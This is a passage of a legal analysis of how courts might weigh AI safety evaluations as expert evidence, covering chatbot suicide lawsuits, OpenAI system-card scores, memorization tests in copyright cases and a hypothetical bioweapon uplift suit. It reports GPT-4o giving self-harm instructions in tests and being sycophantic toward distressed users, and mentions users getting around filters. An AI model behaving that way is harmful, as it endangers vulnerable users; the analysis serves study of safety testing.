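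OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 card, gives the same two scores for GPT-4o and describes the tests. In both tests, an LLM grader checked whether the model's output violated OpenAI's policy. Each score is the share of responses that the grader did not find unsafe, although the complaint calls the scores success rates for "identifying" self-harm content.

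| | Standard test | Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Requests for prohibited content | Mostly multi-turn, less straightforward and closer to real use |
| Difficulty | Too easy to separate recent models | Deliberately hard |
| GPT-4o, self-harm instructions | 100%, in a category that also includes self-harm intent | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o, self-harm intent | Included above | 84.9% |

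The drop from 100% to 73.5% therefore reflects both longer and harder conversations, and the two scores cover slightly different categories. To isolate the effect of length, an expert could make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after fifty exchanges, and compare the answers.

The parents still have a good argument that the lower score bears on breach. People use ChatGPT for long conversations, and OpenAI called the newer set more representative of real use. On August 26, 2025, the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. If so, a perfect score on short requests would be poor evidence that GPT-4o was safe for someone who talked to it for hours every day.

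OpenAI can answer that GPT-4o's 26.5% failure rate does not describe ordinary use, because the company made the newer test set hard on purpose, and that a response can break company policy without injuring anyone. It can also object to the parents' inference that it had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with one-off prompts. GPT-4o's scores on two tests do not show what other testing OpenAI did before releasing the model in May 2024, so the parents would have to establish that from the company's records.

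*Raine* is in California state court, where the judge would apply the state's relevance rules and *Sargon* instead of Rule 702, but these objections would be much the same. A judge could reasonably admit both scores to show that success on short requests did not guarantee success in harder, longer conversations. An expert could not use them to testify that ChatGPT gave Adam harmful answers 26.5% of the time, and his transcripts are far better evidence of what it told him.

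Even a multi-turn test may grade only one reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company's standard evaluations score the last reply in a fixed dialogue. A newer type of evaluation uses a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies, and it scores every reply. This is closer to a real conversation, but the result is the percentage of replies that were acceptable. A model that gave 99 acceptable replies and one set of instructions for suicide would score 99%, so an expert should also report how many conversations contained at least one harmful reply.

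### The model and the product around it

OpenAI tests for prohibited content "without system-level safeguards", according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). ChatGPT may block an answer while the model is writing it or send a sensitive conversation to a different model, so a test of the model alone can overstate how often users receive harmful answers. Such a test can also understate the danger if it uses a blank account, which has no stored memories of the user. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature deepened Adam's dependence on the chatbot.

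The logs of the plaintiff's conversations should show which safeguards were active and whether any of them intervened. If none did, as the Raines allege, a test of the bare model matches what happened more closely than it first appears to. If a filter blocked several answers and the user found a way around it, the expert needs to test the filter too. A developer that cites its safeguards in its defense also needs to test them, because a high refusal rate for the model doesn't show whether a separate filter worked.

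### The version the person used

A model's test scores can change greatly within weeks, so the version tested should match the version in the case. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The score for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, and the score for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. A test of the October version would badly misrepresent the responses a user in crisis received in August.

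GPT-4o also changed over time. Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt on March 28, 2025, alleges in his *Complaint* against OpenAI that the company updated the model in November 2024, in January 2025 and throughout the first half of 2025. Adam used ChatGPT from September 2024 until April 11, 2025. The gpt-oss card does not state which version of GPT-4o scored 73.5%. In its 2026 cards, OpenAI takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models. If it did the same in August 2025, it tested a version of GPT-4o that Adam never used.

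Both complaints also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." OpenAI wrote this on April 29, 2025 about an update it had released a few days earlier and then withdrawn. By then Adam had died and Lines had attempted suicide. Earlier versions may well have had the same fault, but the plaintiffs would need evidence about those versions to prove it.

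An expert who cannot get the exact version can test the ones immediately before and after it. If their scores are similar, the expert can reasonably infer that the missing version behaved similarly. If they differ as much as the two GPT-5 versions did, the expert has little basis for an estimate. Comparing scores across system cards cannot replace this testing, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

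### What a model can do and how often it does it

A red teamer's single success does not show how often ordinary users would get the same answer. That frequency matters for breach, because the care a company should take depends partly on how probable the harm is. A low probability is a weaker defense on causation, because the jury may already have evidence that the unlikely event occurred, such as a transcript in which the model gave an attacker instructions for a weapon.

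OpenAI now estimates how often a new model will violate its policies by simulating a release. It takes past conversations between ChatGPT users and an older model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the result automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy and about 20 in every 100,000 its mental health policy. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers describe the method and report that, when real rates had changed substantially, the simulation predicted them better than deliberately difficult prompts did.

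A simulation of this kind fits a question about all users much better than a score on hard cases does. It fits a case like *Raine* poorly because the new model writes only the last reply, so the simulation cannot show how the model would have affected the conversation over several months. OpenAI also left out conversations containing images, and Adam's last exchanges with ChatGPT included a photograph.

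### General and specific causation

Courts in toxic-tort cases, which concern injuries from chemicals and drugs, separate general causation (whether the substance can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's harm). The plaintiffs in *Daubert* could not prove general causation, and Engilis's case against Monsanto failed on specific causation.

General causation in a chatbot suicide case is whether a chatbot's replies can contribute to a suicide. A test with simulated users cannot establish this, because nobody in the test can be hurt. Large counts of distressed users do not establish it either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Without a comparison group, that figure is compatible with ChatGPT making people suicidal, suicidal people turning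 to ChatGPT, or ChatGPT helping most suicidal users.

A plaintiff may argue that the division does not suit these cases, because nobody needs an epidemiological study to believe that a person can be talked into something, and a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. A developer will reply that suicide has many causes, and that jurors who read only the final messages will overlook the other causes.

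Specific causation will probably be the harder part for plaintiffs. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. Lines's own complaint mentions a traumatic brain injury in 2013 and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in 2024. An existing illness does not defeat a claim, because an injury can have more than one legal cause, but the plaintiff's expert must explain what the chatbot contributed to the injury.

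### Doubling the risk

Plaintiffs who rely on statistics to prove specific causation often face a rule of thumb that the exposure must have more than doubled the risk. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people fall ill without taking a drug and 30 in 10,000 fall ill after taking it. The relative risk (RR) is 3. Of the 30 people who fell ill after taking the drug, about 10 would have fallen ill anyway, so the probability that the drug caused any one of these illnesses is 20/30, or 67%. The general formula is:

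probability of causation = 1 − 1/RR

The formula's result is above 50%, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, only if the relative risk (RR) is above 2. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule under California law when *Daubert* returned to it, but added that a plaintiff could combine a lower RR with other evidence. The formula assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have shown that it can give too low a figure when an exposure causes an illness to occur earlier than it otherwise would have.

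A lawyer might try the formula on evaluation results. Suppose GPT-4o gives harmful answers to 26.5% of requests and a safer model gives them to 10%. (OpenAI's o4-mini, released five days after Adam died, had a 9.9% failure rate on the same benchmark.) Dividing the first rate by the second gives an RR of 2.65, and 1 − 1/2.65 is 62%. The lawyer could easily tell a jury that GPT-4o was therefore more likely than not the cause of death.

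That conclusion would be wrong because the test measured rates of harmful answers, not injuries. The 62% figure is, at most, the share of GPT-4o's harmful answers on the test that the safer model would have avoided. To say anything about deaths, the expert would also need to know how much a harmful answer raises a person's risk.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 distressed users who receive no harmful answer dies, and that receiving one doubles the risk to 2 in 10,000. If 26.5% of GPT-4o's distressed users receive a harmful answer, 1.265 in 10,000 die, compared with 1.10 for the safer model, where 10% receive one. The relative risk of death is only 1.15, and the formula gives 13%. If a harmful answer multiplied the risk by ten, the formula would give 44%. It would give 62% only if nobody died without receiving a harmful answer.

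Even that calculation treats the plaintiff as an average user. If the transcript shows that the plaintiff received a harmful answer, the relevant comparison is with similar people who received a safe one, and no safety evaluation makes that comparison. In the example where a harmful answer doubles the risk, the probability that the answer caused the plaintiff's harm is 50%, just short of what a plaintiff has to prove.

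A figure OpenAI has published could lead to the same mistake. Clinicians reviewed 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rate was therefore about 2.1 times as high, and the formula would give 52%. A judge should not let an expert present that number as the probability that GPT-4o caused a death.

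### Matching the test to the question

The same review is much better evidence that a safer design was feasible, since it compares two models on the same kind of conversation. The plaintiff would still have to show that OpenAI could have built the safer one before the injury, and in federal court might also have to overcome the rule limiting evidence of later repairs. Dates matter even more for proving notice. The 73.5% score appeared four months after Adam's death, so it cannot show that OpenAI had been warned unless the company had similar results earlier.

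| Evaluation | Notice | Feasibility of a safer design | Breach | Causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Yes, if the developer had the result before the injury | Rarely | Yes, if the result called for safeguards that the developer left out | Only that the model could have given the help |
| Uplift study | Yes, if the developer had the result before the injury | Only if it compares designs | Yes, because it helps show how serious the risk was | Whether such help makes people more capable, but not whether it helped this attacker |
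| Single-prompt refusal test | Yes, for failures found before the injury | Yes, if both models received the same prompts | Weak evidence of care if the harm arose in a long conversation | Very little |
| Red teaming or hard, long conversations | Yes, if the failures resembled what later happened | Yes, if both models faced the same attacks or conversations | Yes, if the developer ignored the failures | Only that such answers were possible |
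| Safeguard test | Yes, if it exposed the same weakness | Yes, if it compares the product with and without the safeguard | Yes, if the developer relied on that safeguard | Whether the safeguard would probably have blocked the answer |
| Real-use data or simulated release | Yes, if the developer had it before the injury | Yes, if it compares models | Yes, because it shows how common the failure was | Not for one person |
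| Replay of the plaintiff's messages | No, because it takes place afterwards | Yes, if a safer model available at the time receives the same messages | Little | What a safer product would probably have replied |

Replaying the plaintiff's messages bears most directly on causation because it uses what that person wrote. It works best for a single decisive exchange. Once a safer model gives a different reply, the person would probably have written something different next, so the replay becomes less realistic with every message. It also cannot show whether a better answer would have changed what the person did. For that, the plaintiff will probably need a psychiatrist or psychologist who has studied the person's history and can explain why the chatbot's replies mattered.

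## What judges have ruled on experts who study AI systems

The main rulings on experts who study AI systems come from copyright and business disputes, not from suits over unsafe models. They still address problems that a safety evaluation would raise, such as numbers taken from other people and prompts the tester did not report.

### Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its charitable commitments to him by pursuing profit. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. On March 25, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the Northern District of California found Russell qualified and ruled on each of his four opinions.

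| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted | It related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Irrelevant to the facts in dispute | Admitted | It related directly to Musk's theory of the case |
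| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks | It rested on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted | He had long experience in AI and safety policy, and cited massive private investment |
| If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | Speculative, with extinction probabilities he had not analyzed | Excluded | He was passing on other people's estimates, which could unfairly prejudice the jury |

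Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's safety practices. The judge held that Russell did not need to, because general evidence about AI's risks could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit.

In a negligence suit over a developer's testing, a witness who had never examined that testing could offer only background. The plaintiff would also need an expert who could explain what the developer did and what it should have done.

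The judge readily admitted the third opinion, citing *Fortune Dynamic v. Victoria's Secret*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision that accepted an expert based on forty years in an industry. The drafters' 2000 note to Rule 702 is stricter, in that a witness who relies on experience should explain how it leads to the conclusion. The judge was similarly generous to Musk's damages expert, finding that he had adequately explained why he attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. Experience is a more natural basis for an opinion about companies' incentives than for one about what a model can do. Under *Joiner*, a court would probably exclude an evaluator who called a model safe based on a long career and no test results.

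The judge excluded the fourth opinion because of the source of its numbers. Musk confirmed at the pretrial conference that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own, so OpenAI could not usefully have cross-examined him about them. The judge also applied Rule 403, which allows a court to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. She excluded the opinion "to the extent" that it relied on unsupported probabilities, which leaves some room for testimony about severe risks that rests on the expert's own work. An expert who had run a biological evaluation could describe the results, but any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would have to satisfy Rule 702 separately.

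### The LLM grader in the Mosaic litigation

A judge in the same federal district may soon rule on an LLM grader. In *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML, which has admitted downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books. The authors' expert concluded that an AI model had memorized their works and styles. A model has memorized a text from its training data if it can reproduce that text.

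The defendants want the judge to exclude the authors' witness. Mealey's *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (2026) reported on July 1 their argument that, given the limitations of language models, a witness does not become an expert by prompting ChatGPT and parroting its outputs. The authors replied in August that their witness is an expert in how language models are trained and used. According to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), they argued that he easily passes a low bar for admissibility and that relying on a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him.

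PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) reports that motions to exclude two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley, are pending. The expert who used the grader is probably Shan. A computer scientist of that name helped create Glaze, a program that alters images to stop AI models from learning an artist's style. A former general counsel of the publisher Elsevier is named Mark Seeley.

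The defendants' best argument concerns the expert's method more than his qualifications. A computer scientist who has published research on AI models is likely to be qualified, and using software to grade answers does not change that. But the plaintiff authors must still show that ChatGPT graded this material accurately. Their argument that the bar for admission is low may not help, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Engilis* that there is no presumption in favor of admitting an expert.

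The expert may not need a grader to find copied text. A simple program can search for the longest run of words shared by the model's answer and the book, and the defendants can repeat the search. Deciding whether an answer imitates an author's style takes judgment. The expert could support ChatGPT's verdicts by asking experienced readers to assess a sample of the same passages without telling them where the passages came from. He could also mix in passages from a model that had never trained on the books. If ChatGPT labeled those passages as imitations too, its verdicts probably reflect something other than memorization, such as the genre.

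The finding about style also raises a question of fit. Copyright protects an author's words but not a style, so imitating a style does not by itself prove infringement. The finding could still help show that AI-written books compete with the author's, which matters to fair use, the defense that allows some uses of protected work without permission.

Judge Charles Breyer will hear the motions by video on December 18, 2026, postponed from October 30, along with both sides' motions for summary judgment. He could decide the summary judgment motions without ruling on the grader. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* records that he has already refused to dismiss a claim that Databricks copied books during early development of its DBRX model but not in the model's actual training. Evidence of what the finished model memorized would hardly matter to that claim.

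### Prompting Llama to recite books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge relied on tests of Meta's Llama models to reject one of the plaintiffs' main arguments. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training the models on their books. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models recite their training data, but could not get any of them to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books.

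In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on fair use in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The plaintiffs had argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had harmed their market for licensing books as training data. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. He rejected the first because Llama could not reproduce enough of the books to matter.

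Judge Chhabria accepted that the model could not produce the harmful output to any significant extent, after testers tried hard to produce it and failed. The test fit the case well because the expert used the disputed models and the plaintiffs' own books. A developer defending an injury suit would like a court to treat its red teaming the same way. However, Chhabria was deciding whether the case needed a trial, not whether to exclude an expert, so he did not have to measure the test against the Daubert factors.

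Another test of Llama from the same period had a very different result. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* describes how researchers divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of the whole continuation is the product:

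P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The researchers counted a passage as memorized if P was above 50%. This requires the model to give the correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (the fiftieth root of one half). By this measure, the largest version of Llama 3.1 they tested had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, one of Kadrey's novels.

The two tests are compatible because Llama could recite long stretches of a book widely quoted online but almost nothing from a less famous one. Chhabria's finding was sound for the thirteen authors, but J. K. Rowling's lawyers would have had a much stronger rebuttal. Similarly, a developer should not expect to prove that its model cannot give dangerous laboratory instructions if it tests only obscure ones.

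The researchers' method also finds text that ordinary prompting could miss. If a model has a 1% chance of continuing a passage word for word, a tester who tries ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. The researchers could calculate the probabilities directly because Meta publishes Llama's weights. With a closed model such as ChatGPT, a plaintiff would probably need the developer to run the calculation or provide access.

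Chhabria stressed the limits of his decision. The ruling affected only the thirteen authors who sued, because the suit was not a class action. He also thought they had neglected a stronger argument, that AI-written books could flood the market and reduce sales of the authors' own books.

### A study that the judge never assessed

Authors suing OpenAI in New York tried to support that argument with a paper, "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", by one of their experts, Tuhin Chakrabarty. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to exclude it and contended that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs, Chakrabarty and his coauthors denied this in sworn declarations. On October 6, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein barred the class plaintiffs from relying on the paper and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski.

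The decision is much less significant than it looks because Stein did not decide who had paid for the research or whether its method was sound. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs had already told the court they would no longer rely on the paper, so Stein granted the unopposed motion in a single paragraph. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Mosaic* also filed a notice about the paper, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes as disputed.

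The accusation would be serious if a court found it true. A study that lawyers secretly paid for would not deserve the advantage the Ninth Circuit gives independent research. Developers and plaintiffs who pay for AI evaluations should disclose the payment from the start.

### Autopilot's design in Benavides v. Tesla

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* heard expert testimony about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and returned a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and into a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

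Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, testified for the plaintiffs. She criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for doing too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and held it liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

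Cummings criticized what Tesla allowed drivers to do with its product. An expert can defend that sort of opinion without knowing how often the software makes mistakes, but does need to show that a safer design was practical. General Motors was an obvious comparison here because it already limited its Super Cruise system to mapped highways. In a chatbot suit, an expert could similarly argue that the developer should have ended or redirected certain conversations, and point to a competitor's product that did.

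The plaintiffs also had unusually good data. Tesla said it could not find important records of the crash, but a hacker working with the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer. The records showed what the system had detected before the impact. A chatbot, by contrast, runs on the developer's servers, so an injured user's phone or laptop may hold a copy of the conversation but will not show which filters were active or what they detected.

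### Who has to reveal the prompts

Courts have also had to decide whether someone who tests a model must hand over all the prompts. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors attached to their complaint prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize their books, along with its accurate answers, as evidence that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the books. OpenAI asked for every prompt and answer from the plaintiffs' testing, including those that did not support their claims, and the plaintiffs refused.

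Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) discusses the 2024 ruling. A magistrate judge had ordered the plaintiffs to disclose the unsuccessful tests, but the district judge disagreed. She reasoned that the prompts revealed the thinking of the plaintiffs' lawyers about the case, because the lawyers had written them. The plaintiffs did not have to disclose the rest of the results just because they had used some in the complaint.

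This is a reasonable way to protect lawyers' preparation, but it means the court sees only the results the lawyers chose. If they tried 500 prompts and attached the best 10, nobody reading the complaint could tell. The same problem arises when investigators use test accounts. New Mexico's attorney general built a suit against Meta using accounts that appeared to belong to children. A company facing such evidence will want to know about every account the investigators opened, including those that received nothing harmful.

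Experts who will testify may have to disclose their AI prompts. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an order requiring the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, to disclose an expert's prompts as part of the expert's method. CLF objected that the expert disclosure rules do not cover prompts, that the defendants had never formally requested them, and that the parties had agreed to protect this kind of research material. It also argued that the request came too late and overlapped with the defendants' pending Daubert motion. The district judge paused the order while considering the objection, and the matter was still pending in June 2026.

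CLF's best argument is that prompting a chatbot during research is like using a search engine, and experts do not normally have to record their search terms. That argument would be much weaker for an expert who had evaluated the chatbot itself, because the prompts would be the experiment.

The developer's confidential material may be even harder to get. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California refused to let an expert for artists in a copyright suit see confidential information and source code from Stability AI and other companies. The judge ruled that the expert's work made him a "functional competitor" of the companies, according to *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row* (Konnath, 2025). This reasoning could exclude even experts with no ties to a rival developer, because many people who know how to attack an AI model also build tools or models of their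 own. Judges could instead ask whether the expert would realistically use the secret material and, if so, limit the expert's related work for a period.

### Experts who only used a chatbot

In a separate group of cases, experts used a chatbot to write or check a report about something else, and the judges considered whether the expert had done the work rather than whether anyone had measured an AI model properly. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on political deepfakes, the state's expert on misinformation submitted a declaration with citations that GPT-4o had invented. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration in its January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* and refused to accept a corrected one. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, the plaintiff learned only at the deposition that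 an expert had relied on ChatGPT for a report apparently full of false quotations and citations. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) reports that the plaintiff immediately tried to replace the expert. But in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a suit over an axe whose head came loose, the expert had finished his report on a safer design before asking ChatGPT the same question. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the judge admitted his testimony after a Daubert hearing and saw "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired his judgment.

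### How far the rulings reach

Judges have been most comfortable with experts who can defend their own work and most suspicious of those who repeat someone else's, whether a colleague's estimate or a chatbot's citation. *Kadrey* also suggests that a narrow test on the exact subject of the suit can be more persuasive than a broad one. A plaintiff disputing such a test should run a better one, because general doubts about testing are unlikely to be enough.

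These are all trial court decisions, so other judges need not follow them. None of the cases concerned a dangerous capability evaluation, and the judges did not decide how accurate an LLM grader must be or how much elicitation is enough.

The comparison between *Kadrey* and a biological evaluation is also limited because Meta's expert could check every answer against the printed book. Someone who asks a model for help growing a virus has no such text to compare the answer with, and the answer may be useful even if it matches nothing ever published. A developer that cited *Kadrey* in its defense would therefore have to show that its graders could recognize dangerous help.

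## A worked example: biological uplift studies in a federal court

In this hypothetical lawsuit, a developer releases a language model in March 2026. That summer, a man with no scientific training uses the model while trying to make a biological weapon, and several people fall ill. They sue the developer in federal court for negligence, claiming that it tested the model inadequately for biological misuse before release. No court appears to have heard such a case, so any statement about how a court would rule is a prediction.

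Each side relies on an uplift study. The plaintiffs offer a small study that the developer ran on this model just before release. In it, the model's help more than doubled people's scores. The developer offers a larger randomized trial by outside researchers, who found no significant difference. Both studies copy the design and numbers of real ones, except that the real version of the plaintiffs' study tested different models.

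### The two real studies

The plaintiffs' study copies a trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People who used Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as people with only the internet, and people who used Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Every participant made critical errors.

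Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the real version of the developer's trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus but used safe materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

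| | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 in each group | 77 with AI, 76 without |
| Work | A written plan | Physical laboratory tasks |
| Result with AI | Average score of 63% ± 13% | 4 people succeeded (5.2%) |
| Result without AI | Average score of 25% ± 13% | 5 people succeeded (6.6%) |
| Ratio | 2.53 (no interval given) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

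The people with AI did slightly better on most of the tasks. In cell culture, a routine laboratory skill, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a ratio of 1.25 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.62). After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

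Participants in both studies used Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models is unlikely to fully explain the different results. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic measured the quality of written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people could do the work. A chatbot may greatly improve a novice's plan without making the novice much better at the hands-on work. Anthropic itself called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

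### The plaintiffs' study under Rule 702

The plaintiffs can introduce the study as the developer's own statement, but they also want a statistician to tell the jury what it means. The developer moves to exclude that testimony.

Under Rule 702(a), the developer objects that writing a plan is not the same as making a weapon, so the study cannot help the jury. The plaintiffs reply that the developer chose this test to help decide whether the model was safe to release. The judge would probably admit the study as evidence of what the developer knew about the risk, but it would be much less helpful in deciding whether the model enabled this man to do the laboratory work.

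The objection under part (b) is that groups of 8 to 10 people are too small. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the reference manual for judges, explain that small samples can still be useful, although their estimates may be imprecise and their assumptions hard to check. A gap of 38 percentage points is large enough to show up in a small study. But Anthropic's account of the trial does not define the "± 13%", and the strength of the evidence depends on what it means. With nine people in each group, the possibilities are:

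| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the 38-point gap |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation (how much individual scores varied) | 25 to 51 points |
| 95% confidence interval for each average | 21 to 55 points |
| Standard error of each average | −1 to 77 points |

On the last reading, the result is not statistically significant. The plaintiffs' expert could settle the question in minutes with the individual scores, which the developer should have to produce in discovery. If the expert relied only on the system card, the judge could reasonably find the factual basis insufficient.

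Even on the most favorable reading, the interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.8. A developer using Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 could not have been confident whether the model was above or below it. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the developer needed a larger study before relying on the result.

Part (c) concerns the method. Anthropic has explained that it compares AI with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get, which makes it a sensible control. However, Anthropic does not say in its description of the trial whether it assigned people to groups at random or whether the graders knew who had used Claude. If the more experienced contractors happened to get Claude, the study would exaggerate Claude's effect. The developer might add that few companies use the method. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a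 trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

The plaintiffs can answer that controlled comparisons are standard in medicine and that the developer's own expert relies on one. Calling the study unreliable would also be awkward for the developer, which used it to support the release. The judge would probably find the method reliable if the records show random assignment and blind grading. Without random assignment, the plaintiffs' expert would have to show that the groups were similar at the start.

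The plaintiffs would have the most trouble under part (d) if their expert testified that the model made a successful attack 2.5 times as likely. The study measured points on a rubric, and nobody knows how those points relate to the chance of success. If the rubric gave everyone another 25 points for facts that both groups already knew, the scores would be 88 and 50, and the ratio would fall to 1.76, although the model had helped just as much. Every participant also made critical errors, so the study could not show that the model enabled anyone to write a workable plan. A judge should exclude the claim about attacks and allow testimony about the scores.

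### How often the trial would miss a real effect

The developer's expert wants to testify that AI does not help novices do this kind of laboratory work. Whether the trial can support that opinion depends mainly on its statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% would complete them with it. If so, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and only nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks.

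With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded without AI, so at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant, a rate more than two and a half times that of the internet group. If AI had doubled the success rate, only about ten people with AI would have been expected to succeed, which is too few for a significant difference.

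The chance of detecting a doubling can be calculated for the same group sizes and the test the researchers used, a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level:

| True success rate without AI | True success rate with AI | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 20% |
| 6.6% (the rate in the trial) | 13.2% | About 28% |

The trial would therefore have missed a doubling about 70% to 80% of the time. The paper reports a somewhat higher chance of detection, 36% for a doubling of the odds (successes divided by failures) and 73% for a tripling, but by those figures the trial would still probably have missed a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 280 people in each group.

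The trial still helps estimate the size of the effect. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to 6.9 points higher. The developer's expert can fairly say that this result is hard to reconcile with the increase of more than 20 points the researchers had planned for. The plaintiffs can reply that a much smaller increase would matter if the task were making a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

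### What "not significant" means in court

The plaintiffs will probably cite *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, a unanimous 2011 Supreme Court decision. Investors sued Matrixx, which made a cold remedy called Zicam, for not disclosing reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that it had no duty to disclose the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. Justice Sotomayor rejected that rule because it would "artificially exclude information" that a reasonable investor might consider important (Hamilton, 2011, *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument*). She also observed that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant.

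*Matrixx* helps the plaintiffs argue that a developer cannot dismiss a warning sign just because a study failed to reach significance. But the case was about whether investors had stated a valid claim of securities fraud, and the Court expressly declined to define reliable evidence of causation. The decision does not require judges to admit every weak result. In *In re Zoloft* (2017), for example, the Third Circuit did not require statistically significant studies, but it upheld the exclusion of a statistician who had applied his methods inconsistently.

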